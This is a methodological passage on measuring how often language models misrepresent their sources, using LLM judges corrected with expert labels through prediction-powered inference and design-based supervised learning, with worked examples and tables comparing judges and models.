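Passing the test shows that a model could replace one of these readers, but not that the readers are right. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that reflected only the larger of two groups with different perspectives usually passed. They also advise against using the test when alpha among people is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The flagged rate from a model that passes still needs correcting, as a human checker's does.

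### Combining many model labels with a few expert labels

Political scientists often use a model to label a large collection of texts and then analyse the labels as if they were correct. Egami and colleagues warn against this in *Using imperfect surrogates for downstream inference*, where they found substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals even when 80% to 90% of the labels were right. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) describes two main remedies, prediction-powered inference and Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning. In both, experts label a sample of the texts the model labelled, and researchers use the differences between the expert and model labels to correct the result for the whole collection.

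For an error rate, a refined version of prediction-powered inference uses this formula:

estimated rate = experts' rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate in all sentences − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight w is larger when the judge's verdicts predict the experts' verdicts well. For a judge as accurate as GPT-5 and a true rate of 6%, the best weight is about 0.41. Experts might find that 6.4% of 500 sampled sentences are unfaithful, while the judge flags 10.4% of the sample and 9.9% of the whole collection. The sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged sentences than the collection, so the estimate falls to 6.4 + 0.41 × (9.9 − 10.4) = 6.2%. The gain in precision is modest, since 500 expert labels with this judge give about the same precision as 680 without it.

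In design-based supervised learning, researchers choose the probability that experts check each item, so experts can check suspicious sentences more often. If a judge flags 990 of 10,000 sentences, experts might check half of the flagged ones and 5% of the rest.

| Judge's verdict | Sentences | Checked by experts | Unfaithful in the sample | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
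| Flagged | 990 | 495 | 213 | 2 | 426 |
| Not flagged | 9,010 | 450 | 9 | 20 | 180 |

The estimate is 606 unfaithful sentences, or 6.1%, with a margin of about ±1.2 points. Checking the same number of sentences at random would give a margin of about ±1.4 points. The nine errors found among the unflagged sentences matter a lot because they represent about 180 unfaithful sentences that the judge missed. An audit that reviews only flagged sentences cannot estimate how many the judge missed.

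Both methods work even if the judge is badly biased, since the experts check the output of the model under study. But the formulas treat expert labels as the truth. If experts dispute some sentences, researchers should calculate the estimate twice, once counting those sentences as errors and once counting them as acceptable.

### The evidence for different claims

A critic can claim that a particular sentence misrepresents its source without knowing an error rate, but needs to cite the relevant passage and explain why no reasonable reading of it supports the sentence. The assistant's description of 25 of 219 "analyzed" weather disasters misrepresents its source, which says that researchers analysed only 29. The VeriGray sentence about the relocated chemical plant does not clearly misrepresent its source, which supports one of the sentence's two readings.

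A judge's flag is much weaker evidence of an error when the model being judged rarely makes errors. If GPT-5 judged the VeriGray summaries with the accuracy given above, about 85% of its flags against Qwen3-8B (32% of summaries unfaithful) would be right, but only about 27% of its flags against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3% of summaries unfaithful) would be.

To claim that a model misrepresents sources at a certain rate, a researcher needs a random sample of the model's output on the kind of documents the claim covers, a stated unit, a rule for disputed cases, and enough expert labels to correct for the judge's errors. Tamber and colleagues show how much an uncorrected rate depends on the judge. They had three models judge their own and one another's answers on 511 tasks.

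| Model that wrote the answers | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| o3-mini | 13% | 6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 22% |

The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash more than doubles from one judge to another, but all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last. The claim that one model misrepresents sources more often than another can therefore survive errors that would ruin an estimate of either rate. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, its false alarms cancel out:

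difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

With GPT-5 as the judge, true misrepresentation rates of 10% and 6% become flagged rates of 12.5% and 9.9%. The difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.6, but the order stays the same.

The errors stop cancelling when the models write differently. Suppose model A often adds correct background facts that its sources lack, while model B rarely does. Suppose also that the judge has GPT-5's accuracy on clear sentences and flags 30% of the added facts.

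| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful even if outside facts are allowed | 4% | 6% |
| Correct outside facts | 20% | 5% |
| Unfaithful if outside facts are not allowed | 24% | 11% |
| Flagged by the judge | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Corrected rate | 11.4% | 7.8% |

Model A is more faithful if outside facts are allowed, but the judge ranks it lower. The correction makes this mistake worse by widening the gap from 2.3 to 3.6 points. Under a strict rule, the judge's ranking would be correct, but the gap would be 13 points.

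*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval: 19.4 to 49.3). Prediction-powered inference with separate expert labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

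Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and how much this value differs between models. A low value makes any correction unstable, and a large difference means that the models cannot share a correction. Good results on both checks do not guarantee that a shared correction will work. In mathematics the results were fairly good, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

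Researchers should also compare the models' faithfulness under both a strict rule, which counts disputed sentences as unfaithful, and a lenient rule, which does not. In VeriGray, at least 32% of Qwen3-8B's sentences were unfaithful, while GPT-5's rate was at most 22% even with every disputed sentence counted as unfaithful. Qwen3-8B was therefore less faithful than GPT-5 on those documents under either rule.
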